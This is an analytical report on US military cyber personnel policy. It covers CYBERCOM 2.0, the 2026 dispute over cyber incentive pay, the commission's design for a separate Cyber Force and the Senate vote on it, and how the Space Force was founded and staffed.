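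A service can give cyber forces low priority without being hostile to cyber operations. Former officials told Breaking Defense that a service chief who cannot fill an armoured brigade or an aircraft squadron is unlikely to think first of sending people to Cyber Command. Admiral Michael Gilday, a former head of the Navy, acknowledged in September 2025 that he had not prioritised the readiness of cyber forces as effectively as that of ships, submarines and aircraft.

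The services also kept administrative control of the people they lent. An Air Force major told FDD about a commander who sent new airmen on a 12-week course in cooking, dating and emotional health while their mission was less than 60 per cent staffed. Another commander reportedly believed the NSA was entitled to only 80 per cent of the airmen's time. These are single anecdotes, but one of the main parts of the Pentagon's later reform was a promise to stop pulling operators away for administrative work.

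### Civilians and the Cyber Excepted Service

Hiring civilians can reduce reliance on the services, because civilians can stay in one job for years. The Pentagon hires many of its civilian cyber staff through the Cyber Excepted Service, a personnel system that Congress authorised in the defence act for 2016. These jobs are exempt from the normal federal rules for competitive hiring, so managers can appoint people more directly and have more freedom over pay. In January 2026 Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, promised senators that the department would use these powers "aggressively" (Sutton (2026), in *Written Testimony of the Honorable Katherine E. Sutton*).

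Mark Gorak, a senior official in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in November 2026 that the department was 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. That workforce is nearly 40 times the size of the Cyber Mission Force and includes many people who do more routine work, such as keeping networks secure. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reports that Gorak wants to choose people through timed tests of a particular job's tasks, with AI to help, instead of by their degrees or years of experience. All the department's cybersecurity roles will also require training in AI.

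Easier civilian hiring does little for the shortage of uniformed operators, whom the services still recruit, post and promote.

### CYBERCOM 2.0

General Nakasone introduced the first version of CYBERCOM 2.0 around the end of 2023, shortly before leaving Cyber Command. The Biden administration approved it in its last weeks. Officials under Trump first asked the command to speed it up, then sent it back for more work. The Department of War (2025) announced the revised model on 6 November 2025, conceding that the services' traditional ways of supplying people had not met the needs of cyber operations. The model has seven "attributes", which are really seven changes to how the military builds its cyber teams:

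- **Recruiting:** Cyber Command tests people's aptitude and screens those whom the services want to assign to its teams.
- **Incentives:** people with the same skills and the same job get the same extra pay in every service, and more as their skills improve.
- **Training:** Cyber Command arranges advanced courses as the need arises, for example when an adversary adopts a new technique.
- **Assignments:** operators can serve longer or repeated tours, with time in their own service's cyber units in between.
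- **Specialised missions:** whole teams concentrate on one subject, such as power grids or satellites.
- **Headquarters and support:** the services provide staff for intelligence, command and administration, so that operators can do their own jobs.
- **Unit phasing:** teams alternate between operations and periods of training and recovery.

Longer tours most directly address the problem of operators who qualify and then move away. Under the new model, an operator could spend an extended tour on a national mission team, move to a tactical cyber unit in the same service, and eventually teach newcomers. The department's summary does not specify how long an extended tour should be, and the services would still need to promote people who follow this path. Sutton has said that the best operators should be able to rise without giving up hands-on cyber work, according to GovCIO Media & Research's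 *CYBERCOM 2.0 Seeks to ‘Deny Adversaries Freedom of Maneuver’*.

Cyber Command also gets three new organisations. The Cyber Talent Management Organization finds and selects people, and places liaison officers with each service. The Advanced Cyber Training and Education Center runs specialist courses, drawing on companies and universities as well as the military. The Cyber Innovation Warfare Center develops tools and tactics for the teams. Sutton is overseeing 97 tasks shared among 17 parts of the department.

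The talent organisation held its first hiring event on 27 July 2026 near Fort Meade. More than 300 people came to apply for over 100 civilian posts, from entry level to senior executive. Candidates first took a 30- to 45-minute AI-guided assessment that matched them to particular jobs, and people had completed more than 1,700 assessments before the event. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM’s new Cyber Talent Management Organization hosts inaugural hiring event* (2026) quotes the organisation's director as defining success by the offers it could make there, but doesn't give the number of offers made. The attendance suggests that plenty of people want to work for Cyber Command, but it is weak evidence about the new model because civilian recruits don't depend on the services to release or promote them.

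### The trouble with equal pay

Extra pay has been a better test, because changing it required the services' cooperation. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay, a common scale for five work roles at basic, senior and master levels, which was due to replace the services' own schemes on 1 October. The services received their instructions three weeks beforehand, according to DefenseScoop's *The Pentagon’s new cyber mastery incentive model promised a ‘new era.’* (2026). In the last week of September, the Air Force was still finalising its plans, and a Navy official said much of the work was unfinished.

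Army cyber soldiers had the most to lose, since the Army already paid them relatively well. Bloomberg's *US Hackers Face $1,000 Monthly Pay Cut in Controversial Plan* (2026) cites Army documents showing that soldiers at the basic level would lose up to $1,000 a month, while a small group of masters would gain up to $3,500. The Army's top cyber officer sent subordinates talking points that included telling worried soldiers about a loan programme. Rewarding mastery makes sense if experienced operators are the scarcest, but cutting beginners' pay gives them a reason to leave before they gain that experience.

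In a memo dated the day the scheme started, the Pentagon backed down temporarily, letting people in the five roles on the main cyber teams receive the higher of their old and new pay until 30 September 2027. Cyber troops outside that group keep their old pay. *'Nobody's losing pay'* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the head of Army Cyber Command then assured soldiers that their pay was safe. That is true only for the transition year, although officials have promised to review the deadline before it arrives.

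Officials also told DefenseScoop (*Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*, 2026) that more than 21 per cent of the Cyber Mission Force had earned higher qualifications since June and would get a pay rise. They declined to give details, citing security. If the figure reflects new skills, it is an impressive result for about four months, but some people may have been certifying skills they already had, now that doing so could raise their pay.

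### Who has the last word

Critics of CYBERCOM 2.0 mostly like its seven attributes. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral who supports a separate cyber service, called them "a wonderful list". But he objects that Cyber Command has to fix problems that arise inside the services, none of which treats cyber as its first priority. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls* also quotes Joshua Stiefel, a former congressional staffer, who argues that the service chiefs still control their own people and win every time they clash with a combatant commander. Stiefel sees much of the plan as a repeat of efforts from 2017 and 2019.

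Lieutenant General Chris Weggeman, who used to lead the Air Force's cyber command, thinks Cyber Command itself already has the powers and money it asked for, but too few experienced people to use them. If he is right, giving Cyber Command more responsibility for personnel could make matters worse until it has the staff to handle the work.

Sutton defended the Pentagon's approach by telling senators that career paths, aptitude tests and advanced training would be essential whatever the department later decided about its organisation, and that CYBERCOM 2.0 was "preserving future decision space". Former officials made much the same point to Breaking Defense about the three new organisations. This is a good reason to start now, but it doesn't settle what happens when a service chief refuses to extend an operator's tour. Sutton said the model gives the operational commander "appropriate input"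 into how the services staff, train and equip cyber forces, which is much less than control.

The pay dispute offers some evidence for each side. The Pentagon imposed a common pay scale that the services had never agreed on among themselves, and some people are already paid more as a result. But the Department of War's *CYBERCOM 2.0 Attributes* gave Cyber Command the job of setting standard pay, and in practice the services' old schemes stayed in place after the launch. Each service secretary must now submit a revised pay plan by 1 January 2027. The plans go through Sutton's office to the Pentagon's personnel department for approval.

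## The proposal for a separate Cyber Force

If the four services will not put cyber operators first, one option is to move the operators into a service devoted solely to cyber operations, which supporters call the Cyber Force. In June 2026, a plan to create it failed by one vote in a Senate committee. Supporters argue that an institution built for another purpose will neglect cyber skills however many rules Congress writes to prevent it, an argument that could apply to other scarce skills too. Opponents think the rules can still work, and that founding a new service would take up years and experts that the country can't spare.

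Erica Lonergan, a scholar at Columbia University, and Mark Montgomery, the retired admiral, argued for a Cyber Force in FDD's 2024 study. FDD's *Building the Future US Cyber Force* (2025) set out their design. The new service would be mainly responsible for recruiting, training and equipping people for offensive and defensive cyber operations and for cyber intelligence. Lonergan and Montgomery left out information operations, running and securing the Pentagon's networks day to day, and emerging technologies such as AI. But by June 2026, supporters were citing AI, including Claude Mythos, as a main reason to create the service quickly.

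### What the commission designed

In August 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), working with FDD, launched the Commission on Cyber Force Generation. Its 22 members included retired officers, business leaders and former heads of military cyber organisations. They published their report on 3 June 2026.

The commission's leaders told reporters, on a call that FDD (2026) transcribed, that they had assumed the president had already ordered a Cyber Force and had worked out what should happen next. They did not ask whether the country needs one. Montgomery wanted a plan ready because a crisis could bring the order suddenly, and he recalled the first head of the Space Force describing several weeks as its only member. Agreement among 22 experts on most of a design means that a Cyber Force is probably feasible, but because the commission took the decision as given, its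 work isn't evidence that the country should build one.

The commissioners recommended about 20,000 active-duty members, with 6,000 civilians to start. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also proposed a Cyber National Guard of 3,500 to 5,000 instead of an ordinary reserve, so that both the states and the federal government could call on it. The active force would be more than three times the size of the Cyber Mission Force but still small compared with the Pentagon's whole cyber workforce.

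Cyber Command would keep planning and running operations, while the Cyber Force would recruit and train people, certify them as ready and develop their tools. According to MeriTalk, the commissioners believe Cyber Command has gradually taken on duties that belong to a service. If they are right, the talent and training organisations that Cyber Command has just opened under CYBERCOM 2.0 would presumably move to the Cyber Force, and the current reform might become the new service's foundation. The commission thought the Cyber Force could begin work within 12 to 18 months, and advised building it up in phases instead of simply transferring everyone.

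Each service would keep its own networks. Joshua Stiefel, a former congressional staffer who co-chaired the commission, told reporters that the administrators who run and secure a network would stay with their service, while the people who hunt for intruders, sometimes on the networks of allies who invite them, would belong to the Cyber Force. His co-chair, Edward Cardon, is a retired general who once ran Army Cyber Command and led the first offensive task force against the Islamic State. Cardon wanted teams of no fixed size and said a mission might need three particular specialists rather than a standard team of 40.

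### A service without sergeants

The Cyber Force would have no enlisted ranks. Everyone in uniform would be either a commissioned officer or a warrant officer, who is a technical specialist ranking just below commissioned officers. Stiefel argued that anyone who completes operator training has earned the rank of warrant officer. Commissioned officers would follow a managerial career and warrant officers a technical one, much as engineers at Google can be promoted without becoming managers. The Space Force has almost as many officers as enlisted members, and Stiefel said this balance was causing "some issues."

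Pay is part of the commissioners' reasoning for dropping enlisted ranks. According to Task & Purpose's *Officers only*, they wrote that, given the existing pay scale, they "could not articulate valuable reasons" to keep those ranks when the same people could serve as warrant officers. Jeremy Thompson, who spent 21 years in the Air Force as an enlisted airman and then an officer, told DefenseScoop that dropping them would throw away a long tradition over "just a money issue".

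The Navy's and Marine Corps' enlisted on-net operators are among the people a Cyber Force would most want, so it would have to promote them on arrival or risk losing them. According to Task & Purpose, the commissioners seemed to favour promotion but did not specifically call for it.

Civilians would do far more of the work in a Cyber Force than in other services. Montgomery roughly estimates that a Navy operational unit is about 2 per cent civilian, and can imagine Cyber Force units that are half civilian. Civilian hackers would not have to meet military grooming standards or serve a tour as a recruiter. But the Pentagon can already hire civilians directly, so the case for a uniformed service weakens as the share of the work they can do grows. Todd Harrison, a defence budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Push for Separate ‘Cyber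 Force’ Builds, but Questions Remain* that the Pentagon first has to establish whether it needs people in uniform for cyber operations, and how many.

### Inside the Army or on its own

The Marine Corps sits within the Department of the Navy, and the Space Force within the Department of the Air Force. A Cyber Force could join the Department of the Army in the same way, or it could have its own department and civilian secretary. The commissioners set out both options but did not agree on a recommendation.

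They thought the Army and a Cyber Force were alike because both plan around the individual, while the Navy and the Air Force plan around ships and aircraft. But a service of 20,000 could struggle for attention beside the much larger Army, and some commissioners said the Army's culture had never absorbed cyber operators well. Putting the Cyber Force in the Army's department might repeat, at the department level, the neglect that its supporters want to end.

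A separate department would avoid this, but the commissioners warned that it would take "significant time and resources". The Congressional Research Service raises further questions for Congress, such as whether the new service's chief would join the Joint Chiefs of Staff and whether the legal limits on the number of generals would have to rise.

### One employer, one pay scale

Montgomery told reporters that the head of a Cyber Force, unlike the four service chiefs, would treat cyber as the "number one priority". Congress could also hold one chief responsible more easily than four when teams were understaffed.

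Congress has already tried giving Cyber Command more power. Stiefel, who worked on these laws for almost seven years, noted that its commander has had authority since 2017 to oversee incentive pay and the length of assignments. But the law requires the commander to act "in coordination with the military service chiefs", and Stiefel said this clause had made the power unusable. Without the clause, the chiefs would lose some control over people they are legally required to organise, train and equip. Stiefel concluded that Congress has no authority left to give Cyber Command unless it takes some from the services.

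The common pay scale that the Pentagon imposed in 2026 partly answers Stiefel. Supporters expect pay to be more secure in a service that plans its whole budget around cyber operators. Stiefel compared this pay to the extra pay of paratroopers in the 82nd Airborne Division, which nobody talks about taking away.

Other arguments for a new service are weaker. The military recognises five domains of war (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), and Stiefel objects that it has built services for only four of them. Adding a fifth would match services to domains, but would not necessarily produce better operators. Montgomery says China has about ten times as many offensive cyber operators as the United States. But Montgomery also told reporters that, according to someone at the NSA, the American military was closer to having enough people than Montgomery had implied and mainly lacked masters, its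 most skilled operators. Masters need years of practice, so this is a stronger argument for better careers than for a larger force.

In *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, Lonergan and Montgomery (2026) criticize the military services that supply Cyber Command's people. They deny that creating a separate Cyber Force would be a judgment on the command's performance. Some of the resistance to the proposal comes from people who think reformers are blaming Cyber Command.

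### Cost, disruption and distance

Two former heads of Cyber Command, Timothy Haugh and Paul Nakasone, want to give CYBERCOM 2.0 more time before anyone creates a new service. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service*, Nakasone calls training the hardest part of the job and says "We could not get the services to line up" behind the standard that Cyber Command needed. His remedy is CYBERCOM 2.0, which puts Cyber Command in charge of advanced training. Montgomery replies that the services deserved patience for the first three to six years but have now had twelve.

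Both blame the services, but they disagree about whether Cyber Command can now fix the problem from outside the services. The Pentagon announced its revised model only in November 2025, and an operator can take nearly three years to qualify, so the results that would settle the question won't be available for some time.

Some former officials also fear that a reorganisation would disrupt the teams just when the country needs them ready. A phased start would reduce the disruption, but it would not add experienced operators, and a new service would need some of them as instructors and staff officers. Montgomery suggested keeping about 80 per cent of operators on operations at any time, with 10 per cent in training and 10 per cent teaching or recruiting.

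The commission estimated that the service would cost $10 billion to $11 billion to set up and about $20 billion a year to run. Stiefel said this was "really not new money". The 2027 budget request already includes $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations, and the services already pay the people who would move to the new service. The setup estimate is consistent with Stiefel's claim. Subtracting the $7.7 billion from it leaves $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion, or $115,000 to $165,000 for each of the 20,000 active members, which is plausible for pay and benefits.

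The running cost of $20 billion a year is harder to explain this way. Even if the whole $7.7 billion moved to the new service, it would still need another $12.3 billion a year, or about $400,000 for every member, civilian and part-timer. Either the $20 billion covers much that the Pentagon now pays for under other budget headings, or much of it would be new spending.

A more practical objection is that a separate service could distance cyber specialists from the forces that need them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that adversaries increasingly keep their military networks off the internet, so some attackers have to get physically close. The Air Force's EA-37 Compass Call, a jet that jams enemy defences, can deliver cyberattacks too. If the Air Force's cyber specialists belonged to another service, it might have to wait for them,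 and an infantry division or a fleet could have the same problem.

Separate employers need not cause such delays. The Marine Corps has no medics of its own, so the Navy supplies medics who deploy with Marine units. A Cyber Force could lend operators to an Air Force squadron in the same way. But the squadron would then depend on another service's priorities, a problem Cyber Command complains of today.

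### Special Operations Command as a model

Congress could model Cyber Command on Special Operations Command instead of creating a new service. It created Special Operations Command in the 1980s to oversee elite units such as the Navy SEALs and the Army's Green Berets. Members of these units still belong to their own services, but the command trains them for special operations and has its own budget line, Major Force Program 11, for equipment that only they need. Cyber Command already has some similar powers, so this would mean extending them and making the services comply.

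Cardon doubts that a fund for special items would be enough. An Army division commander uses the equipment the Army supplies, but a cyber commander may have to develop new tools, and AI is shortening the time available. Cardon thinks this requires money, developers and links with industry well beyond what such a fund would provide. This seems a better argument for a larger fund than for a new service. Stiefel's point about the service chiefs' consent is harder to answer, because a fund for equipment would not stop a service from reassigning an operator.

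The military services' recruiting also suits Special Operations Command much better than Cyber Command. Montgomery complains that the services test recruits on push-ups, sit-ups and running but never ask whether they can write code in Python. When the Navy finds recruits with outstanding test scores, Montgomery says, it tries to persuade them to go into nuclear power.

A stronger Cyber Command would also give its leader more to do. Cardon warned that CYBERCOM 2.0, taken to its logical end, would make one person responsible for running operations, generating the force and directing the NSA. General Rudd already runs operations and directs the NSA, and he has part of the responsibility for generating the force.

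### The votes of 2026

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, did not wait for more evidence about CYBERCOM 2.0. Defense One's *Cyber Force?* (2026) reported in May that she wanted to create the new service under the Army through an amendment to the 2027 defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the amendment by 14 votes to 13 in a closed meeting in June. Nextgov's *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (2026) reported that nine Democrats and four Republicans voted for it, while four Democrats and ten Republicans voted against.

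Opponents of the amendment mainly objected to its timing, according to The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap*. Congress had already ordered a study from the National Academies, with Gillibrand's support, and opponents wanted to see it first. Unlike the CSIS commission, the academies must consider whether a separate service is advisable at all and compare it with improving the present system. In June they expected to finish by the end of the year. Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the committee's cyber panel, also argued for waiting because AI is changing how the military handles cybersecurity, but Cardon sees that change as a reason to act.

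In the House, Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee proposed a different kind of Cyber Force. Ogles compared it to the Coast Guard in the text of his amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *United States Cyber Force Act of 2026* (2026). It would protect critical infrastructure while Cyber Command concentrated on fighting. The commission had deliberately avoided mixing military and homeland-security powers in this way. Jen Easterly, a former head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency who has also worked in banking, told a National Academies committee in May that it would "not feel like a natural thing" for active-duty troops to defend private infrastructure.

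The Senate committee turned Gillibrand down but ordered an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organisation and resources for its growing duties. Its bill would also create an under secretary of defense for cyber, information and networks, who would serve as both the Pentagon's chief information officer and its principal cyber adviser. According to The Record, the present chief information officer and Sutton's policy office disagree about where ordinary network security ends and cyber operations begin. Creating a Cyber Force would also require settling that question, because the commission would leave network security to the services.

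The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the defence bill on 8 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Provisions from one chamber's committee can change or disappear before the final version, and proposals that fail one year can return. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Cyber Force With No Enlisted?* notes that Congress dropped a similar plan for a space service in 2017, two years before it created the Space Force.

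## The founding of the Space Force and the transfer of its people

People were arguing for a space service well before 2017. In November 1998 Senator Robert Smith of New Hampshire called for a large shift of money into space and raised the possibility of a Space Force, because he thought the Air Force's leaders would always put aircraft first. According to Khan (2025), in *A Conditions-Based Look at a Cyber Force*, the Air Force's civilian head, F. Whitten Peters, replied that it was doing "a pretty darn good job of space stewardship" with the budget it had, and that Congress would do better to increase that budget than to pay for a new bureaucracy. Khan, an Air Force intelligence officer, notes that the Army had used similar arguments against airmen before the Air Force became independent in 1947.

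A commission led by Donald Rumsfeld reported in January 2001, the month he became Secretary of Defense. It warned of a "Space Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack on American satellites. The commission advised against a separate military department for the time being, but thought a space corps inside the Air Force might make sense later. Little came of the idea, even under Rumsfeld. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan drew attention away from it, and according to Khan the Air Force's leaders regularly resisted the commission's findings.

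In 2017 Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama proposed a Space Corps within the Department of the Air Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Space Corps Question* quotes Rogers as saying that space would never be a priority "if you get out of bed every morning thinking about fighters and bombers". Rogers also wanted to stop the Air Force from taking money from space budgets in lean years. The House put the Space Corps into its defence bill, but the Senate's version prohibited one (Harrison 2017). The Air Force's secretary and its top officer opposed the plan. So did Jim Mattis, the Secretary of Defense, who wrote to a congressman that a new service would probably take a "narrower and even parochial approach to space operations" and that he was trying to reduce overheads.

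Congress left the Space Corps out of the final act and instead added a section of law about Air Force Space Command, which ran most military satellites. Two years later, it replaced that section with one establishing the Space Force, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*.

President Trump broke the deadlock in June 2018, when he told the Pentagon to create a Space Force "separate but equal" to the Air Force, but his formal directive of February 2019 called for a service within the Department of the Air Force. Khan writes that the Air Force then accepted the change as inevitable and helped to carry it out. Khan's account does not suggest that new evidence had changed its leaders' minds. Critics had pointed out that airmen won their independence after showing what air power could do in the Second World War, and that space forces had never had a similar chance.

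### A separate service with borrowed firefighters

The law that Trump signed on 20 December 2019 gave the Space Force its own head, the Chief of Space Operations, who sits on the Joint Chiefs of Staff but reports to the Secretary of the Air Force. Congress authorised no extra military posts, so the new service's uniformed members had to come out of the Air Force's existing total. The law treated them as members of the Air Force for pay, benefits and retirement. It also capped spending on the Space Force in 2020 at $72.4 million. Breaking Defense's *Cautious Congress Makes Space Force AFSPC In All But Name* (2019) concluded that the Space Force would be a renamed Air Force Space Command until Congress let people transfer from the other services.

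To keep the new service small, the Air Force continued to supply the people who guard the Space Force's bases, repair its buildings, provide its medical care and handle its personnel files. GAO's *Space Force* (2026), an audit of the service's workforce, counted 7,296 of these people in fiscal 2025, nearly half as many as the Space Force's 15,392 members.

The Space Force therefore did not have to create its own version of every military trade, but it depends on another service's priorities for support, much as Cyber Command does for its operators. The Air Force decides how many support staff the Space Force needs, and in fiscal 2025 it filled only 78 per cent of those posts. At one launch site, the unit in charge of launches closed one of the base's six fire stations because of the shortage. Leaders of one of the unit's squadrons told the auditors that providing enough fire crews for a launch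 left the rest of the base vulnerable in an emergency.

The Air Force command in charge of this support asked for enough money and people to raise it to the Air Force's own average, but did not get them. Space Force officials said they had little part in the decisions. The two services still renewed their agreement in October 2024 without major changes.

### Sixteen thousand assigned, about half transferred

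On the day Congress founded the Space Force, the Secretary of the Air Force renamed Air Force Space Command and assigned its staff of about 16,000 military and civilian personnel to the new service. The military staff were still members of the Air Force, and could join the Space Force only by taking a new commission or enlisting again.

In May 2020, more than 8,500 active-duty airmen from 13 career fields volunteered to transfer to the Space Force, according to its article *8k Airmen volunteer to go to space*. The Space Force chose 2,410 of them, all from space operations, to start transferring on 1 September. The other volunteers worked in fields that both services needed, such as intelligence and cyber operations. In April, 86 graduates of the Air Force Academy had joined the Space Force directly as its first new officers.

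Air Force space work outside Space Command moved separately. Edwards Air Force Base announced a plan to transfer 23 such missions within three to six months, each once the heads of both services agreed it was ready. The posts would move to the Space Force, but the people in them would stay where they were.

GAO's figures show where the members of fiscal 2025 came from:

| Source | Military | Civilian | Total |
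|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Space Command | 5,035 | 3,368 | 8,403 |
| Other Air Force space work | 1,546 | 643 | 2,189 |
| Army satellite operations | 302 | 200 | 502 |
| Army missile-warning stations | 90 | 7 | 97 |
| Navy satellite communications | 17 | 79 | 96 |
| Space Development Agency | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| Growth since the founding | 2,995 | 1,043 | 4,038 |
| **Total** | **9,985** | **5,407** | **15,392** |

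Only 8,403 people, about half of the original 16,000, appear as transfers from Air Force Space Command. Many of the others were probably support staff who stayed in the Air Force while working on what became Space Force bases. The 8,403 transfers and the 7,296 support staff in 2025 add up to 15,699, close to the original figure. The match may be partly coincidence, since the two counts are more than five years apart.

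### What the Army kept

Todd Harrison, a defence budget expert, warned in a 2019 interview with Breaking Defense that unless the other services handed over their space units, the country could end up with "four Space Forces". He compared this to 1947, when Congress created an Air Force but the other services kept their own aircraft.

Congress later allowed transfers from the other services. *Space Force selects more than 900 personnel to transfer FY22* (JBSA News, September 2021) reported that the Space Force had picked 670 service members and 259 civilians from those services for fiscal year 2022. Some had applied as individuals, and others belonged to Army and Navy units due to move. GAO's table shows only 695 people arriving with such units, so GAO may have counted the individual volunteers under growth.

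The Army gave up its satellite communications work and the ground stations that warn of missile launches. It kept its 1st Space Brigade and its own corps of space officers, who advise ground commanders and deploy with them. A division commander may need to know at short notice whether the enemy is jamming GPS, and an officer who belongs to the Army is easier to send. The same worry about distance between specialists and commanders comes up in the cyber debate. The Army's choice partly confirmed Harrison's fear, though on a small scale. About 93 per cent of the people who transferred came from the Air Force, so the Space Force mostly inherited that service's habits.

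### The National Guard units

The Air National Guard, whose units belong to the states until the federal government calls them up, also had space missions. Its supporters wanted a Space National Guard. The Air Force thought this would create high overhead costs for a few hundred people, and in 2024 it asked Congress for permission to move the units into the Space Force. The federal government normally needs a governor's approval before it changes a state's Guard unit, and governors of both parties objected to losing that right.

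Congress sided with the Air Force in the defence act for 2025. The Space Force took over the missions on 1 October 2025 and expects about 200 full-time and 350 part-time members of the Guard to follow. Members can refuse to transfer, and the Air Force must then retrain them and find them a place elsewhere in its reserves. The Space Force could therefore receive a mission without some of the people who know how to do it.

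### Why the spy satellites stayed out

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs American spy satellites, would have been the most valuable addition to the Space Force, but Trump's 2019 directive excluded it. The NRO is part of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, and its director answers to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

Putting the NRO under a military service would have raised the same conflict between military and intelligence needs that Cyber Command and the NSA have never settled. A satellite can photograph only a limited number of places in a day, and the head of a military service might favour military commanders' needs over the CIA's. It would also have drawn the intelligence agencies and their committees in Congress into a fight that was already hard to win. The Space Force instead sends people to work at the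 NRO, where they help to design, launch and maintain its satellites.

### General Raymond's two jobs

The Pentagon had re-established Space Command, the combatant command for space, in August 2019. Its commander, General John Raymond, also led Air Force Space Command, so he was the obvious person to head the Space Force when that organisation became the new service. The 2019 act let him do so without a new Senate confirmation. It also authorised the Secretary of Defense, for one year, to let the head of the Space Force command Space Command as well.

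In his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020*, Trump (2019) objected to part of this on constitutional grounds. Raymond held his post at Space Command by presidential appointment, so in Trump's view only the president could remove him from it. The objection had no practical effect, because Raymond was to hold both jobs.

Raymond gave up Space Command in August 2020, four months before the year ended, and James Dickinson, an Army general, replaced him. Having one person lead both the service and the command was useful while both were being staffed largely from the same pool, but it made less sense afterwards. A commander who also heads the service has no separate service chief to complain to if he is unhappy with the people it supplies.

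Splitting the jobs was also far easier than it would be at Cyber Command, which depends on the NSA, because Space Command could expect forces from the Space Force whoever was in charge. Congress also gave the space arrangement an expiry date, whereas it set conditions that the Pentagon must meet before ending Cyber Command's dual hat. An expiry date puts the burden on whoever wants to keep a temporary arrangement, which may be why this one stayed temporary.

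### Moving between full-time and part-time service

In most services, someone who leaves full-time duty but wants to keep serving part-time has to join a separate reserve organisation with its own posts and promotion system. The Space Force Personnel Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2023 as part of the defence act for 2024, removes this division for the Space Force. Full-time and part-time members, whom the service calls Guardians, will belong to one organisation and share one process for assignments and promotion.

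Suppose a captain who tracks satellites wants to spend three years at a launch company. Under the new system she could go part-time, help train new operators for a few weeks a year, then return to full-time duty with what she had learned in industry. The Space Force wants part-timers mainly for training, headquarters work and mission support. It plans to have them serve in specific roles when it needs them, rather than on regular weekends like traditional reservists.

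The Space Force expects up to 400 full-time and 812 part-time members of the Air Force Reserve to transfer under the act. With the Guard members, the total is about 1,800 people, but they began moving only in fiscal 2026. Kelley, in *USSF Statement of Ms. Katharine Kelley for HASC MP Hearing*, told Congress that the transfers had "preserved critical expertise". Her claim is plausible because the people were already trained, but she was speaking for the service. Whether Guardians who leave for industry come back is a harder test, and the results will not be known for several years.

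The Space Force has two other ways to get technical skills without waiting for junior officers to develop them. One is direct commissioning, in which an experienced specialist enters as an officer at a rank that reflects earlier civilian work. The service has used this for a small number of cyber officers. The other is to train its own programmers, known as Supra Coders, in an intensive course of about three months, after which they write and update software for Space Force units. The course is too short to produce a senior engineer, but someone who has operated a satellite system and can also write code may spot a useful fix that a contractor would miss.

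### Growth without enough people

The Space Force has grown quickly for a government body. Between fiscal 2021 and 2025, its enlisted and civilian numbers each rose by more than 80 per cent, and its officers by 27 per cent. Officers make up nearly half of its uniformed members, compared with about a fifth across the services, a high share mostly inherited from Air Force Space Command. Its first separate budget request, for fiscal 2021, was about $15 billion. For fiscal 2026 the administration sought about $40 billion, a third of it through a one-off spending bill. Part of the growth came from programmes that other organisations had previously paid for.

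Recruiting has gone well. FDD argued in its 2024 study that a small service can pick highly skilled people while larger ones have to fill their ranks, and GAO confirms that the Space Force has met its target every year. But the target for fiscal 2025 was only 1,103 people. Senior leaders now want to double the number in uniform within a decade. That would require a net gain of about 1,000 people a year, which the present rate of recruiting could deliver only if almost nobody left.

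Even so, the service has too few people for its work. It filled 13,500 of the 18,000 positions it said it needed in 2025, according to Defense One (2026). GAO's figures show that the Space Force had funding for 87% of the positions it considered necessary and had filled 75%, so better recruiting could close only about half of the gap without more funding.

The 18,000 figure is doubtful, because some units still use estimates from Air Force Space Command that nobody has revised. The Air Force's staffing analysts have studied five units or headquarters staffs in detail. They raised one cyber squadron's requirement from 104 people to 154 and cut a headquarters staff from 361 to 270. In total, the five had asked for 1,252 people and the analysts thought they needed 1,250. Five cases are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that the overall figure could be roughly right even if many units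 have the wrong number.

Such studies take between six months and two years, by which time a unit may have a new mission. The methods also suit the Air Force, where many squadrons do similar work, better than the Space Force, where a squadron may be the only one of its kind. Federal News Network's *Space Force doesn’t know how many personnel it needs, watchdog finds* (2026) quotes the service's top enlisted leader telling lawmakers that its numbers were "insufficient for the missions we have been assigned". He is probably right, but the Space Force can't yet show Congress how large the shortfall is.

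Civilian losses have made the shortage worse. Officials calculated that 14 per cent of the civilian workforce left in 2025, when the Trump administration offered federal employees incentives to resign or retire early. GAO divides the departures into 557 Space Force civilians and 241 Air Force civilians who supported the service, which would put the Space Force's own loss nearer 10 per cent. A hiring freeze and the end of remote work also took away two of the service's ways of competing with private space companies. By July 2026 Space Systems Command, which buys the satellites, was trying to hire 100 civilians a month, and the service had asked for 2,800 more civilian posts in its 2027 budget, according to Air Force Times' *Space Force must continue to rebuild civilian personnel staff after cuts* (2026).

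Contractors outnumber the Space Force's own people. The service estimates that it used the equivalent of 17,100 full-time contractors in fiscal 2025, up from about 10,400 four years earlier. It bases such estimates on spending because it doesn't consistently record how many contractors it has or what they do. These gaps in its records make it hard to judge how much expertise it could keep if a contract ended.

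### Training and readiness

The Space Force has its own schools, which has let it set a common standard. Since late 2024, all new officers have taken the same course in space operations, intelligence, cyber, engineering and acquisition before they specialise. Cyber Command still lacks an equivalent for the officers the older services send it.

But the training command had only 65 per cent of the staff it needed in fiscal 2025, partly because it was moving its headquarters to Florida. It also relies on Air Force bases and instructors for basic training. Its officials said they could double the number of enlisted people they train by using contractors and temporary buildings, if they had the money and clear instructions.

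The Space Force also has a serious shortage of cyber specialists, and officials complained that it assigns many of them to ordinary IT support. A service devoted to space can evidently neglect a skill that is secondary to its main work, as the older services did.

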